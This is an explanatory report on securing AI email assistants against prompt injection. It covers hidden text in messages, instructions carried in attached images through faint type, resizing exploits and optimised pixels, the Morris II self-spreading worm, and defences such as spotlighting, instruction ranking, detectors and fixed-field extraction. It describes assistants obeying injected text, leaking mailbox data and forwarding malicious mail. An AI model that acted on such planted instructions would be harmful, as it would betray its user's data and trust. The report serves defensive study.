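# Security requirements for AI email assistants that write replies and read attached images

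## What does an AI email assistant do, and what can a stranger's message make it do?

An AI email assistant is a program that reads, sorts, summarises and answers mail for the owner of a mailbox. It relies on a language model, an AI system that responds to text with text. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini do some of this work inside Outlook and Gmail, and smaller products connect to a mailbox with the owner's permission. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures in which 36% of consumers had given AI agents access to their email.

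Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, so much of the text an assistant processes comes from strangers. The assistant also has access to correspondence that the owner would never show those strangers, and in many products it can reply to them.

Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts department uses an AI email assistant. An email that appears to be from a supplier arrives with an invoice attached as an image. It asks the clerk to confirm the amount and to send future payments to a new bank account shown on the invoice. The request may be honest, or a fraudster may have written it, with a false account number but nothing else wrong. Or someone may have put text meant for the assistant in the message or image, hidden from the clerk. To reply, the assistant has to read the image, look up the order in older mail and write to someone outside the company, all before anyone knows which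 kind of message it is.

### From arrival to reply

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides an email assistant into three parts. The model interprets text and proposes the next step. A layer of ordinary software around it, called the framework or middleware, assembles the model's input and carries out what the model proposes. The email service stores the messages and sends new ones. The model can affect the mailbox only through software whose developers could restrict what it does.

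When the supplier's message arrives, the email service stores it and adds a few header lines, such as the result of its checks on the sending domain. The sender controls nearly everything else, including the subject, the body, the attachment, the name shown beside the address, and any "earlier conversation" quoted underneath, which the sender can invent. All of this is untrusted content, meaning anything in the assistant's input written by someone other than its user or its operator (the company that configures and runs the assistant). The definition deliberately includes messages from colleagues, since a colleague may have forwarded a stranger's text or lost control of an account.

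Next the software parses the message, converting its raw format, usually HTML, into text for the model. The operator's code does the conversion, but the sender supplied the content, and at this point the model's input can differ from what the clerk sees. An HTML message can contain text that a mail program does not display. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to written characters, also includes some characters with no visible form. Microsoft (2026) points out that a language model receiving a copy of the email will process these characters even though no person can read them.

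The sender controls everything in the attached invoice image, which the software processes separately. Either a text-recognition program extracts the text, or the software passes the image to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

To check the amount, the assistant also needs the purchase order and perhaps last year's invoices. It gets them through retrieval, which automatically selects stored messages or files and adds them to the model's input. The clerk's request may set the search terms, but if the assistant works from the incoming email alone, the supplier's wording influences the search. The results can include the clerk's own sent mail, notes from colleagues, and messages that strangers sent weeks ago, so a hostile email can take effect long after it arrives. IDM's *Threat Spotlight*, which carries an analysis by the email security company Barracuda, describes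 a message that needs no interaction from the recipient and stays in the inbox until an employee asks the assistant for help with something else. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) explains that in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed, an innocuous question could bring such a message into the model's input.

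The software now puts everything together. Wu and colleagues write the model's input at step t as

C_t = ⟨P_sys, I_u, M_t, Ω⟩

where P_sys is the system prompt, the operator's standing description of the assistant's role and limits; I_u is the user's current instruction; M_t is whatever mailbox content the software has fetched so far; and Ω is the set of tools on offer, such as searching, drafting, sending and deleting. The operator controls the first and last of these and the user controls the second. Strangers wrote a good part of M_t. If the assistant answers mail while the clerk is away, I_u shrinks to a standing order along the lines of "deal with supplier queries", and M_t supplies nearly all the detail about what to do.

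The model uses this input to produce either text or a tool call. A tool call is a request for the surrounding software to do something, such as search the mailbox or send a message. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the mailbox content for step t+1, and the cycle repeats. Wu and colleagues stress that the same user request can therefore lead to different actions, depending on which messages the assistant has read along the way. For example, a sentence in an old email fetched at the second step can shape what the assistant sends at the fifth.

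The cycle ends with a reply, addressed by default to whoever wrote the original message. The model composes the reply using material from several people, at least one of them a stranger, but the recipient will read it as coming from the clerk.

### Four operating modes

Products differ in how much of this they do alone. In read-only mode, the assistant summarises the supplier's email and answers the clerk's questions about it, but changes nothing in the mailbox. In draft-only mode, it saves a reply in the drafts folder, and the clerk edits it and sends it from the ordinary mail program. With send on approval, the assistant issues the send request, but software holds the message until the clerk approves it. With unattended sending, the assistant sends the reply confirming the amount without the clerk's approval.

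Draft-only and send-on-approval assistants can look alike on screen because a person clicks a button in both, but only the send-on-approval assistant has permission to send email. A faulty or misleading confirmation window therefore cannot make a draft-only assistant send a message.

Read-only mode is the least risky, but it can still leak data. The software that displays the assistant's answer may load an image from an outside server or show a link for the user to click, and the web address of either can carry data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists both as ways a tool can communicate with the outside world.

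### Instructions and data in one stream

A conventional mail program stores and displays the body of an email, and takes its commands from buttons and menus. A language model has no comparable division. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, explains that the system prompt, the user's request and the fetched emails all end up in one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Models cannot reliably tell how much weight an instruction deserves from where it came from. The assistant is useful because it follows instructions in ordinary language, but this means it can also follow instructions in the supplier's email.

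Prompt injection is text or an image that someone places in untrusted content so that the model treats it as an instruction. Researchers often call this *indirect* prompt injection. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) contrast it with direct injection, in which the attacker is the person typing to the system. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and a single poisoned document can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it. They also distinguish injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something it was trained to refuse. An injected request to forward an invoice may not need a jailbreak, because the assistant forwards invoices every day.

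Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Both attacks work by mixing commands with data. Brodt and colleagues think the comparison has since become misleading, citing the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has said that prompt injection is not SQL injection. Unlike a database's response, a model's response to the same command varies from run to run. Damage from SQL injection generally stays inside the database, while prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to change or access. Programmers can also prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, but language models offer no equally firm separation.

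A model does not obey every instruction it finds in an email. Wu and colleagues tried injection templates from earlier research on email agents and measured attack success rates (the share of attempts that reached their stated goal) of only 4.58% to 8.13%. They attribute the low rates to the system prompt, which ties the agent to its role, and to safety training, which makes the model reluctant to carry out openly harmful requests. They then tested an attack written for email, which presented the harmful action as routine mailbox upkeep so that it did not openly conflict with the model's task. This attack succeeded in 353 of 480 controlled trials, or 73.54%. Willison's warning that an attacker can "easily" trick such a system therefore seems about right for tailored attacks, though too strong for crude ones.

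### Willison's condition for data theft

A buyer can apply Willison's "lethal trifecta" test without knowing anything about the model inside an assistant. An assistant is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward that could carry the data away. Security people use the term "exfiltration" for the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it.

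By design, an assistant that answers strangers combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The mailbox holds the private data, and incoming messages are the untrusted content. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only the victim's email address. In most other applications, an attacker must find a channel to a server he controls. Here the assistant's reply can carry private data to the attacker, because he sent the message it is answering. Allowing the assistant to write only to the original sender does not block this route.

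Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people found such flaws between 2023 and 2025. He notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by closing the route by which data got out. The maker of a document summariser can do that with little loss to the product. The maker of an assistant that writes replies can block suspicious links and images, but cannot block replies without giving up the product. The remaining option is to narrow one of the three conditions for each task, for example by letting the assistant see only the supplier's own correspondence when it answers the supplier.

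The test covers only theft. An assistant that does not meet all three conditions can still do other kinds of damage.

### What can go wrong

Wu and colleagues group the consequences of a successful attack into four categories: privacy harvesting, phishing email sending, deceptive output and email service pollution. A slightly different division suits the invoice example because it shows what the assistant must be able to do before each harm is possible.

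| Harm | Example | What the assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Private data in a reply | The confirmation to the "supplier" also lists a competitor's prices from another conversation | Access to other mail; a reply that leaves |
| Mail sent in the user's name | The payments team receives a note from the clerk's address asking it to change the supplier's account number | The right to send to third parties |
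| Deleted or altered mail | The real supplier's last email, with the old account number, disappears | The right to delete or change messages |
| A false summary | The clerk reads that the bank has already verified the new account | Only the ability to summarise |
| Spread to other mailboxes | The reply carries the injected text to a recipient whose own assistant then processes it | A reply that leaves, and a second assistant |

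Of the attacks a stranger's message can carry out, producing a false summary requires the fewest capabilities, and it works even on an assistant that can only read email. In July 2025 a researcher submitting to 0din, a programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI products, demonstrated this on Gemini's email summaries. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) reports that hidden text in a message led Gemini to add a false security alert, with a bogus support number, to its summary. The attack sent no data out of the mailbox and depended on the user believing a summary that appeared under Google's name and calling the number. When Kev Breen of the security company Immersive repeated the test some days later, the technique still worked, though the summary now opened by mentioning a hidden warning in the email.

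Mail sent in the user's name is dangerous because colleagues trust it. Chadha's *Your email knows where your money is* describes a Barracuda simulation in which an attacker used Copilot to find a pending transfer of $247,500 in a chief executive's mailbox, then wrote from that mailbox asking the finance team to change the bank details. The message was genuine in every respect the team could check, and they paid. A forwarding rule hid their replies from the executive. The simulated attacker had already taken over the accounts, so the exercise is not evidence that a stranger's email could have done the same. It does show that an assistant can find such information within seconds, and that few checks stand between a changed account number and a payment.

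The main evidence that an attack can spread between mailboxes comes from the laboratory, where the research worm Morris II passed from one email assistant to another. Brodt and colleagues treat this kind of movement as a separate stage of an attack, because the people affected need not have had any contact with the original sender.

Some failures happen without an attacker. The assistant may address a confirmation to the wrong person with the same surname, or promise payment by Friday when nobody agreed to that. A company can estimate how often such mistakes occur by testing the assistant on ordinary mail. That estimate is a poor guide to the risk of prompt injection, because an attacker can keep changing the wording until it works. A clerk who reads each reply before it is sent may catch both a price leaked through prompt injection and an invented promise, but removing hidden text from incoming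 messages does not prevent the invented promise.

Defences against prompt injection do not stop plain fraud. If the supplier's email is a forgery with a false account number and no hidden text, the assistant can summarise it accurately, as intended, and the company may still lose the money. The company can guard against this by checking the new account with the supplier, using a telephone number already on file.

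### What attackers have sent so far

Most of what is known about these attacks comes from researchers, who choose a product, set up a mailbox, try attacks until one works and tell the vendor. Wu and colleagues hijacked all 63 email applications they examined, with fewer than two attempts on average before the first success, and 22 vendors formally acknowledged the risk. TechRadar reported that the security company Salt Labs sent an email that caused the AI agent Manus to run the researchers' code on a server. Manus displayed a warning to the user only after the code had run, and its maker has since patched the flaw. This research shows that such attacks are possible, but not how often criminals use them.

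On 7 October 2026 Barracuda published findings from actual phishing mail, which Infosecurity Magazine summarised. One campaign targeted both the person and their AI assistant in a single message. It carried a password-protected attachment and gave the password in the body, which hinders scanning. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malware. The message also contained hidden text that could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent, in case the person had overlooked the message. The sample had the same mailbox as sender and recipient and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge mail by reputation.

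Barracuda also described an invoice email very similar to the clerk's. It contained hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add a false priority action changing the vendor's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. This is an old fraud carried out through a false summary, and it would work even against an assistant that isn't allowed to send anything. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Infosecurity Magazine's account describes what the hidden text *could* make an assistant do, but gives no instance of an assistant complying or a company losing money. The findings are good evidence that criminals have begun to write for assistants as well as for people, but weak evidence that these attacks are common or successful.

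They nevertheless go further than earlier reports. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025), published that July, reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails, but its detailed example was the Copilot flaw, which researchers had found. The same month, a Google spokesman and a Gartner analyst both told IT Brew that they had not yet seen active attacks of the kind demonstrated on Gemini. In August, *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) covered a Gmail phishing campaign that did contain possible hidden prompts, but these apparently targeted automated security analysis, and the recipient's assistant played no part.

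Much of the hidden text in phishing mail is also aimed at filters, which makes attacks on assistants hard to count. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes emails in which phishers hid a sportswear newsletter or an entire romance novel in tiny type, hoping that an AI-based filter would judge the whole message harmless. Sublime Security, the company that found them, saw a few dozen distinct cases in one week and did not see the trick work. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes more than a million retail-themed phishing emails that also used hidden text to get past filters.

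Microsoft researchers wrote a search for invisible characters in email because those characters can carry instructions to an assistant. The search matched roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day, and volumes stayed high on weekdays for about three months. When the researchers examined a sample, they found no instructions to an assistant. The senders had split words such as "funding" with an invisible character so that filters would not recognise them. Counting every match as prompt injection would therefore have greatly overstated the number of attacks.

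A count that does claim to isolate prompt injection appeared in late November. Microsoft says that its Defender filter caught almost 10,000 attempts by email in four weeks and now quarantines such messages with the mail it is most confident is phishing, according to Touil (2026) in *Microsoft*, a report on the email-industry site SMTPedia. That is roughly 350 a day, very few compared with the millions of messages in the February campaign. The count includes only attempts that one company's filter recognised, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount. It also does not show whether the assistants behind the filter would have complied.

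## How can an attached image carry instructions, and what should happen to it first?

The phishing email that Barracuda described carried its instructions as hidden text, which a filter can search. The supplier's invoice is an image, so a filter that inspects only text can't search it. The assistant still has to read the amount and account number from the image, and the software that does this may also read anything else the sender put there.

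### Two routes from picture to model

On the first route, a text-recognition program converts letter shapes in the image into characters and passes only those characters to a language model. Much of the layout is lost, which matters for an invoice, where a number's meaning depends on whether it appears beside "total" or "tax". The program may also misread a digit of the account number and pass on the error without flagging it. The company gets a transcript that people can read and filters can search, but the transcript also puts the sender's words into the model's input as ordinary text.

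A vision-language model takes the picture directly. An encoder divides the image into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers, which enter the model's input beside the text tokens. The model can use the layout, the logo and a handwritten note in the margin, but it may miss small print if the image is too coarse. This route produces no transcript, and *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters inspecting only text cannot flag an attack hidden in an image. The encoder also responds to exact pixel values, so an attacker can influence the model with patterns that contain no letters.

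Giving a model an image directly appears less risky than giving it the same words as text. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of harmless, conflicting instructions, one typed and one in a picture. Across 420 queries per model, the models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the typed instruction. They then hid instructions in documents and gave each document to ten models, once as text and once as an image of the same text. They counted an attack as successful if the model issued the tool call specified in the hidden instruction.

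| Model | Success with the document as text | Success with the document as an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 64.3% |

This suggests that running text recognition on the invoice can make an attack stronger, because it converts the attacker's words to text, the form in which models most readily follow instructions. There are two reasons for caution. First, Zhang and colleagues made their own test images, in plain black type on white, and state that their method offers no protection against images crafted by an attacker. Second, future models may not show the effect. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to training, which teaches models to follow instructions mostly through text, and it weakened when they trained models further on harmless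 instructions in image form.

### What a sender can put in the picture

The simplest method is readable text. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) placed 12 different instructions across photographs in large purple letters, with success rates from 73% to 100%. Anyone looking at those photographs would notice the text, but an extra sentence among the payment terms of an invoice is much easier to miss. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that all the models it tried could read text placed on a picture of a tiger, but only the larger ones could follow it as an instruction, so their greater capability made them more vulnerable. Capability is now a poor guide to vulnerability, since the table above has very capable models at both ends of the range.

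Text can also be too faint for people to see. Pale grey letters on a white page may be only a few brightness levels darker than the background, and the clerk will not see them on an office screen. The difference is still in the file, so software that raises the contrast of poor scans before text recognition can make the letters as clear as the rest of the page.

**Resizing** an image can produce text that was not visible in the original. Many AI services shrink large images before passing them to the model, calculating each new pixel from several original pixels and giving some more weight than others. An attacker who knows the calculation can prepare an image that looks ordinary at full size but shows an instruction once shrunk. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this on Gemini CLI, a command-line tool from Google. The user uploaded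 a harmless-looking picture, and the tool sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The tool gave no preview of the shrunken image, and its settings approved every tool call automatically.

The security company Trail of Bits had similar results with Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI product Genspark, among others. Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, showed the full-size picture on screen but gave the model the smaller one. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, and its tests date from August 2025, so they don't show how those products behave today.

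Later tests put some limits on the danger by showing that the attack's success depends heavily on image size. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 instructions with 10 kinds of scene to make 300 test images. The researchers asked each model what text it could see, and counted a success only if the model missed the instruction at 512 by 512 pixels and found it at 64 by 64. The average success rate across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash was 58.75%. It dropped to 17.68% when the smaller size was 128 pixels, and to 5.60% at 336 pixels.

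These rates don't measure whether the models obeyed the instructions they read. When the researchers showed the same images to AI agents that operate a web browser, the images changed the agents' behaviour in only about 4% of cases. A useful assistant also wouldn't shrink an invoice to 64 pixels across, because the invoice would be illegible. *Chameleon* (2025) reports much higher success, 87–91%, for images altered to exploit resizing. Part of the gap may be because its method refined each attack through roughly 12 to 16 queries to the target system, whereas Zhao and colleagues fixed their images before querying any of the four models. A stranger emailing the clerk normally can't test attacks on the clerk's own assistant, but he could buy the same product and test them on that.

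An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate tiny changes across a whole picture that push the model towards a chosen answer. People see nothing unusual. Nguyen and colleagues tested such attacks on four open models, which anyone can download, and average success was between 86% and 90%. One goal was to make the model call a tool that deletes all of the user's emails. The researchers' defence looks for unusual activity inside the model and regenerates any answer that depends on it. It reduced average success to at most 0.6% against attackers who knew the model but did not know about the defence. Running it requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that rents a closed model from a supplier cannot add it.

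Attacks of this type work much less well when the attacker cannot tailor the image. *VisInject* (2026) reused each altered image across different questions on four open models and compared 6,615 pairs of answers. The alterations disrupted 66.4% of the answers but delivered the attacker's intended content in only 0.756%, so counting every changed answer as a success would overstate the attack's effectiveness almost ninetyfold. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026), images optimised on one older open model succeeded more than 90% of the time on four other older models, but about 8% of the time on a newer one. Altered pixels therefore seem to be mainly a problem for assistants built on open models. An attacker who does not know which model the clerk's assistant uses is more likely to succeed with readable or faint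 text.

An image file can also mislead through a QR code, its metadata or its file name, because the sender can put any text in them. A QR code holds text that people cannot read by eye, usually a web address or payment details, and it may contain a different account number from the one printed beside it. Some software also passes the model the file name and metadata, such as a caption or the name of the camera.

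PDFs call for particular caution because they can store the visible page and its text separately. Scanners make documents searchable by placing an invisible layer of recognised text over a photograph of the page. Software that extracts the text layer does not read the image. If the two differ, the clerk could see the real supplier's account number while the assistant processes another one, or an instruction that appears nowhere on the visible page.

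The 2025 and 2026 experiments above used uploaded files, benchmark pictures and web pages, not images attached to emails sent to a working assistant. Their percentages are useful for comparing methods of attack, but they do not measure the risk to the clerk's mailbox. An experiment two years earlier did use an email attachment, but on a much weaker model.

### Morris II and self-spreading messages

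In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an email assistant in a laboratory to find out whether a malicious message could spread from one assistant to the next without anyone clicking on it. They named the worm Morris II, after the 1988 Morris internet worm. Its two variants spread by different means.

In the image variant, the assistant used LLaVA-7B, a small open vision-language model, to classify each email as spam, something to reply to or something to forward, and ordinary code acted on the classification. The researchers took a genuine advertisement, which the model had correctly labelled as spam, and used their copy of the model to alter the pixels of the attached picture. The label changed to "forward", and the assistant sent the message, picture included, to contacts the model had chosen from earlier mail.

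The researchers did not measure how often the attack would spread, because they reasoned that forwarding guaranteed it. They measured only which contacts the model picked, in 80 runs on one mailbox of eight emails. In a separate test with ten pictures, longer texts were harder to force on the model. The image variant therefore showed that an attachment could trigger forwarding on one small model that the attacker possessed. The safeguard that failed was in the surrounding software, which sent mail to other people based on one word from a model that had just processed a stranger's picture.

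The text variant relies on retrieval to select the attacker's email as background when the assistant writes to somebody else. The email's text then makes the model do two things: add private data to the new message, and repeat the malicious text so that the next mailbox receives it too. If G is the model, x the malicious text, and w and y the harmless text around it, the researchers write this as

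G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

where ‖ means "followed by" and the payload is the harmful content, such as a list of phone numbers. Because x appears in the output as well as the input, the process can repeat at the next recipient.

The text variant was tested on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro with 50 emails from one author's account. When retrieval supplied 5 to 15 emails, Gemini Pro followed the malicious text every time, but retrieval selected the malicious email in only 5–10% of cases. With 20 to 30 emails, retrieval selected it more often, but the model complied less reliably. Overall, one new mailbox was infected for every two to five emails received.

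The revised study used a larger sample, 100 emails from each of 20 employees of the former energy company Enron, and the model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cohen and colleagues calculated overall success by multiplying the rates of three events: retrieval selects the email, the model copies the malicious text, and the model reveals private data. Overall success was around 20% when the assistant wrote replies or expanded drafts with 20 emails as background. They then simulated a chain of 20 mailboxes, assuming that retrieval always selected the message. The combined success rate for copying and data theft stayed above 90% until the eleventh mailbox and fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth. The 2025 conference version, which Cohen (2025) summarises in *Here Comes the AI Worm*, reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 more within one to three days. At a 20% success rate, compromising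 20 assistants would take about 100 emails written with the infected assistant's help, which is a lot for most people but plausible for a shared customer-service mailbox.

The stolen data went to whoever the infected user was writing to, not to the attacker, because the application chose the recipients and the malicious text could not change them. The researchers acknowledge that a person who reads each draft before sending it can also notice the added material, but they think it bad practice to depend on users to make up for a system's flaws. They proposed a guardrail called Virtual Donkey, which checks for suspicious similarity between the model's input and output. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. They also suggest ending the automatic addition of new mail to the collection that retrieval searches, but that would leave the assistant without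 the supplier's latest correspondence.

Later research has moved away from email. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) groups Morris II with "prompt infection", Lee and Tiwari's term for malicious instructions that pass between cooperating AI agents. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) spread text across three open-source agent systems in a three-step chain. An agent saved the text in one of its own files, reloaded it on a schedule and then passed it on. The researchers also optimised the text to survive summarising, so an assistant that paraphrases mail may not stop a determined attacker. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) covers a different mechanism, in which a language model drives the worm and plans its own break-ins. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and treats Morris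 II, rightly, it seems, as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as a worm seen on public email systems.

### What should happen to the invoice before the assistant uses it

The software can remove much of this material before any model receives the picture. The order of the steps matters because each one depends on the earlier ones.

**The software should accept only a few file types.** For invoices, PNG, JPEG and PDF are probably enough. The software should identify the type from the file's content, because the sender chose its name. This excludes formats such as SVG, a text-based image format that can contain links and scripts, but it doesn't stop an instruction in the pixels of an ordinary JPEG. Trail of Bits recommends refusing oversized images instead of shrinking them. That would reject many invoices photographed with a phone, so an accounts department will probably have to allow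 some shrinking and rely on the preview described below.

The assistant should **open the file in a sandbox**, a process that the operating system cuts off from the network, the mailbox and other files. Programs that decode images and PDFs are complicated and sometimes have flaws, and a malformed file can exploit one to run the attacker's code. The sandbox limits the damage that code can do. It has no effect on prompt injection, because an invoice with a hidden instruction is a valid file.

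**Do not fetch remote images.** An HTML email can include a picture by giving its web address, so that the picture stays on the sender's server. Fetching it tells the sender that someone, or some software, has processed the message. The server can also supply one picture to the assistant and another to the clerk an hour later. If the company uses only images that arrived inside the message, both work from the same file, and the sender can't change it afterwards. Pictures attached to the message are still as dangerous as before. (Image addresses in the assistant's own answers are a separate problem, on the way out.)

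The software should **re-encode the picture** by decoding the file into plain pixels and writing a new file from them. This removes metadata and anything added to the end of the file. For a PDF, the software should draw each page as an image and discard the text layer, so that the assistant works from what the clerk can see. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the PDF's words will also carry less authority with a vision-language model because they reach it as a picture. QR codes survive re-encoding, so the software should either ignore them or decode them separately and compare the account number inside with the printed one.

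Re-encoding is a weak defence against text in the pixels. Zhao and colleagues found that general-purpose changes to the image gave little protection against their resizing attack. Checking whether the model reads the same text at several sizes worked better, cutting the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, but this check detects attacks rather than cleaning the image. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a stronger cleaning method that regenerates the whole image removes nearly every optimised attack but may erase fine text, such as the account number on an invoice.

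**The clerk should see the image the model received.** The software should save the picture after all shrinking and conversion, and display that copy beside the assistant's answer. Trail of Bits recommends such a preview whenever software transforms an image. If the software uses text recognition to read the image, it should show the clerk the transcript as well. The clerk can then see text that appears only after resizing. Faint text may still escape notice in the picture, though it will show up in a transcript. Optimised pixel changes remain invisible, and the preview doesn't help in unattended mode because nobody is there to check it.

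**Extract the facts into fixed fields.** A model that has no tools receives the picture and fills in a short form. Ordinary code checks each entry, and only the checked entries go on to the part of the assistant that writes replies. A hidden instruction to forward the clerk's mail then has no effect of its own, because the model that reads it cannot forward anything and the form has no space for a sentence. For the supplier's invoice, the form might look like this:

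| Field | What the code accepts | What the code compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A name from the company's own list | The sender's address on file |
| Invoice number | Up to 20 letters, digits and hyphens | Invoices already paid |
| Amount and currency | A number and a three-letter code | The purchase order |
| Due date | A calendar date | The agreed payment terms |
| Account number | The standard format, with valid check digits | The account on file |

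A fixed format is not enough by itself. The LLaVA model in Morris II also returned its answer in a fixed format, but one of the fields determined what the assistant did next. The fields should only describe the invoice, with none for a recommended action, a recipient or general notes.

Extraction cannot prevent a false value in a correct format. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) ran 3,000 injection attempts against models producing compliance records from industrial documents, and 1,953 succeeded. Attempts to falsify values were the most effective in every task, with a success rate of 74% in procurement, the task closest to the clerk's. Attempts to break the expected format succeeded 61–71% of the time. Code that rejects malformed entries can catch a broken format, but it cannot detect that a well-formed account number is wrong unless it has something to compare the number with.

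The last column of the table therefore matters most for the invoice. If the invoice is fraudulent but contains no hidden instruction, the form will contain the fraudster's account number, copied correctly and with valid check digits. That number won't match the account on file, so the software can hold the bank details for the clerk to check by telephone while the assistant confirms only the amount. The same comparison would catch a false number entered because of a hidden instruction. A company could also have text recognition and a vision-language model each fill in the form, and ask the clerk to check the invoice when the results differ. An image optimised against one model is unlikely to produce the same wrong digits in both, though readable text could still mislead both.

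The body of the supplier's email is harder to treat this way because no short list of fields will cover everything the assistant may have to answer, such as a complaint about a late delivery or a question that nobody foresaw.

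## Can the model be made to ignore instructions in incoming mail?

The model has to read the body of the supplier's email as ordinary prose. Developers have four main ways to keep it from treating that prose as instructions. They can strip out text that the clerk can't see, mark the rest as untrusted, choose a model trained to rank instructions by source, or scan each message for embedded instructions with a detector.

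### Cleaning the text

Senders can hide text in HTML, for example by setting the font size to zero or using white letters on a white background. Software that searches for known tricks will miss new ones, so it is safer to lay out the message as a mail program would and keep only the text a reader could see. Deleting the hidden text rather than quarantining the whole message avoids blocking a lot of legitimate mail, since many newsletters contain a hidden line that supplies the inbox preview.

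Some invisible Unicode characters are needed to join letters in Persian and several Indian scripts or to combine emoji, so deleting all invisible characters would garble some messages. The software can safely delete one group, which duplicates the ordinary alphabet in invisible form and has almost no legitimate use in business mail.

Language models also use reserved strings of characters to mark where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. If an email contains such a string and the software passes it on unchanged, the model may mistake the rest of the email for a new request from the user. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which the top-ranked teams often used this trick. The organisers removed the strings from incoming mail in the contest's second phase.

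Cleaning would have removed the hidden instructions from the invoice email that Barracuda described, but it does not remove instructions in text that the clerk can see. One successful email in the contest contained nothing hidden and read like a hurried note from a colleague asking for a favour.

### Marking a stranger's words

Delimiters are markers that show the model where untrusted content begins and ends. If they are always the same, a sender can type the closing marker in an email so that the text after it appears to be outside the untrusted block. A random code in the marker prevents this, as long as the sender can't learn the code.

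Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, can also mark every word. In the version used in the contest, the software replaced each space in the email with a short random string. The system prompt told the model that text containing the string was data and that it should not follow instructions there. With harmless content, the change looks like this:

```
Before: Could you confirm the delivery date for order 2041?

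After:  [mail 7QX2 begins]
        Could^k4^you^k4^confirm^k4^the^k4^delivery^k4^date^k4^for^k4^order^k4^2041?
        [mail 7QX2 ends]
```

The model can still understand the question, as it must to answer it. Nothing outside the model enforces the marking, however. The string is a strong hint about where the words came from, but the model may still act on them.

### Ranking instructions by source

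Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by their source. In instruction-hierarchy training, they give it examples of conflicting instructions and reward it for following the system prompt over the user, and the user over text that a tool has fetched. This only helps if the assistant's software puts incoming mail in the part of the input reserved for tool results. If it pastes the supplier's email into the clerk's request, the model can't tell that the email should rank lower.

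Meta SecAlign, a model built to resist prompt injection, was trained on pairs of answers to the same input. This method, called preference training, adjusts the model towards the better answer, which in this case is the one that ignores the injected instruction.

Ranking the user's instructions above those in an email settles conflicts between them, so it helps most when the email asks for something the user plainly doesn't want. It helps less when the user has given a broad instruction such as "deal with supplier queries", because almost anything a supplier asks for is then arguably part of the job, and the model may find no conflict.

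### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a classifier meant to recognise prompt injection before the assistant acts on it. The kind that needs the least computing power is a small text classifier trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shield. An LLM judge is a second language model prompted to check whether a message contains an attack. It needs more computing power, and it has to process the attacker's words itself. TaskTracker, a research method, compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the mail for signs that its task has changed. This requires access to the model's internals, but the model can be separate from the assistant's.

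Because attacks are rare, false alarms matter as much as missed attacks. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains prompt injection. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless mail will produce about 500 false alarms for each real attack, even if it catches every attack. An accounts department will not investigate 500 messages to find one attack, so somebody will probably make the detector less sensitive or switch it off.

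### The LLMail-Inject contest

Abdelnabi and colleagues built a simulated email assistant and invited the public to attack it. The simulated user asked for a summary of recent emails or for information on a topic. Participants wrote an email that was added to the others, and tried to make the assistant send a message the user hadn't requested. At the hardest of the four levels, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email. Participants couldn't see the assistant's output, but they knew which defence they faced and learned how far each attempt had got.

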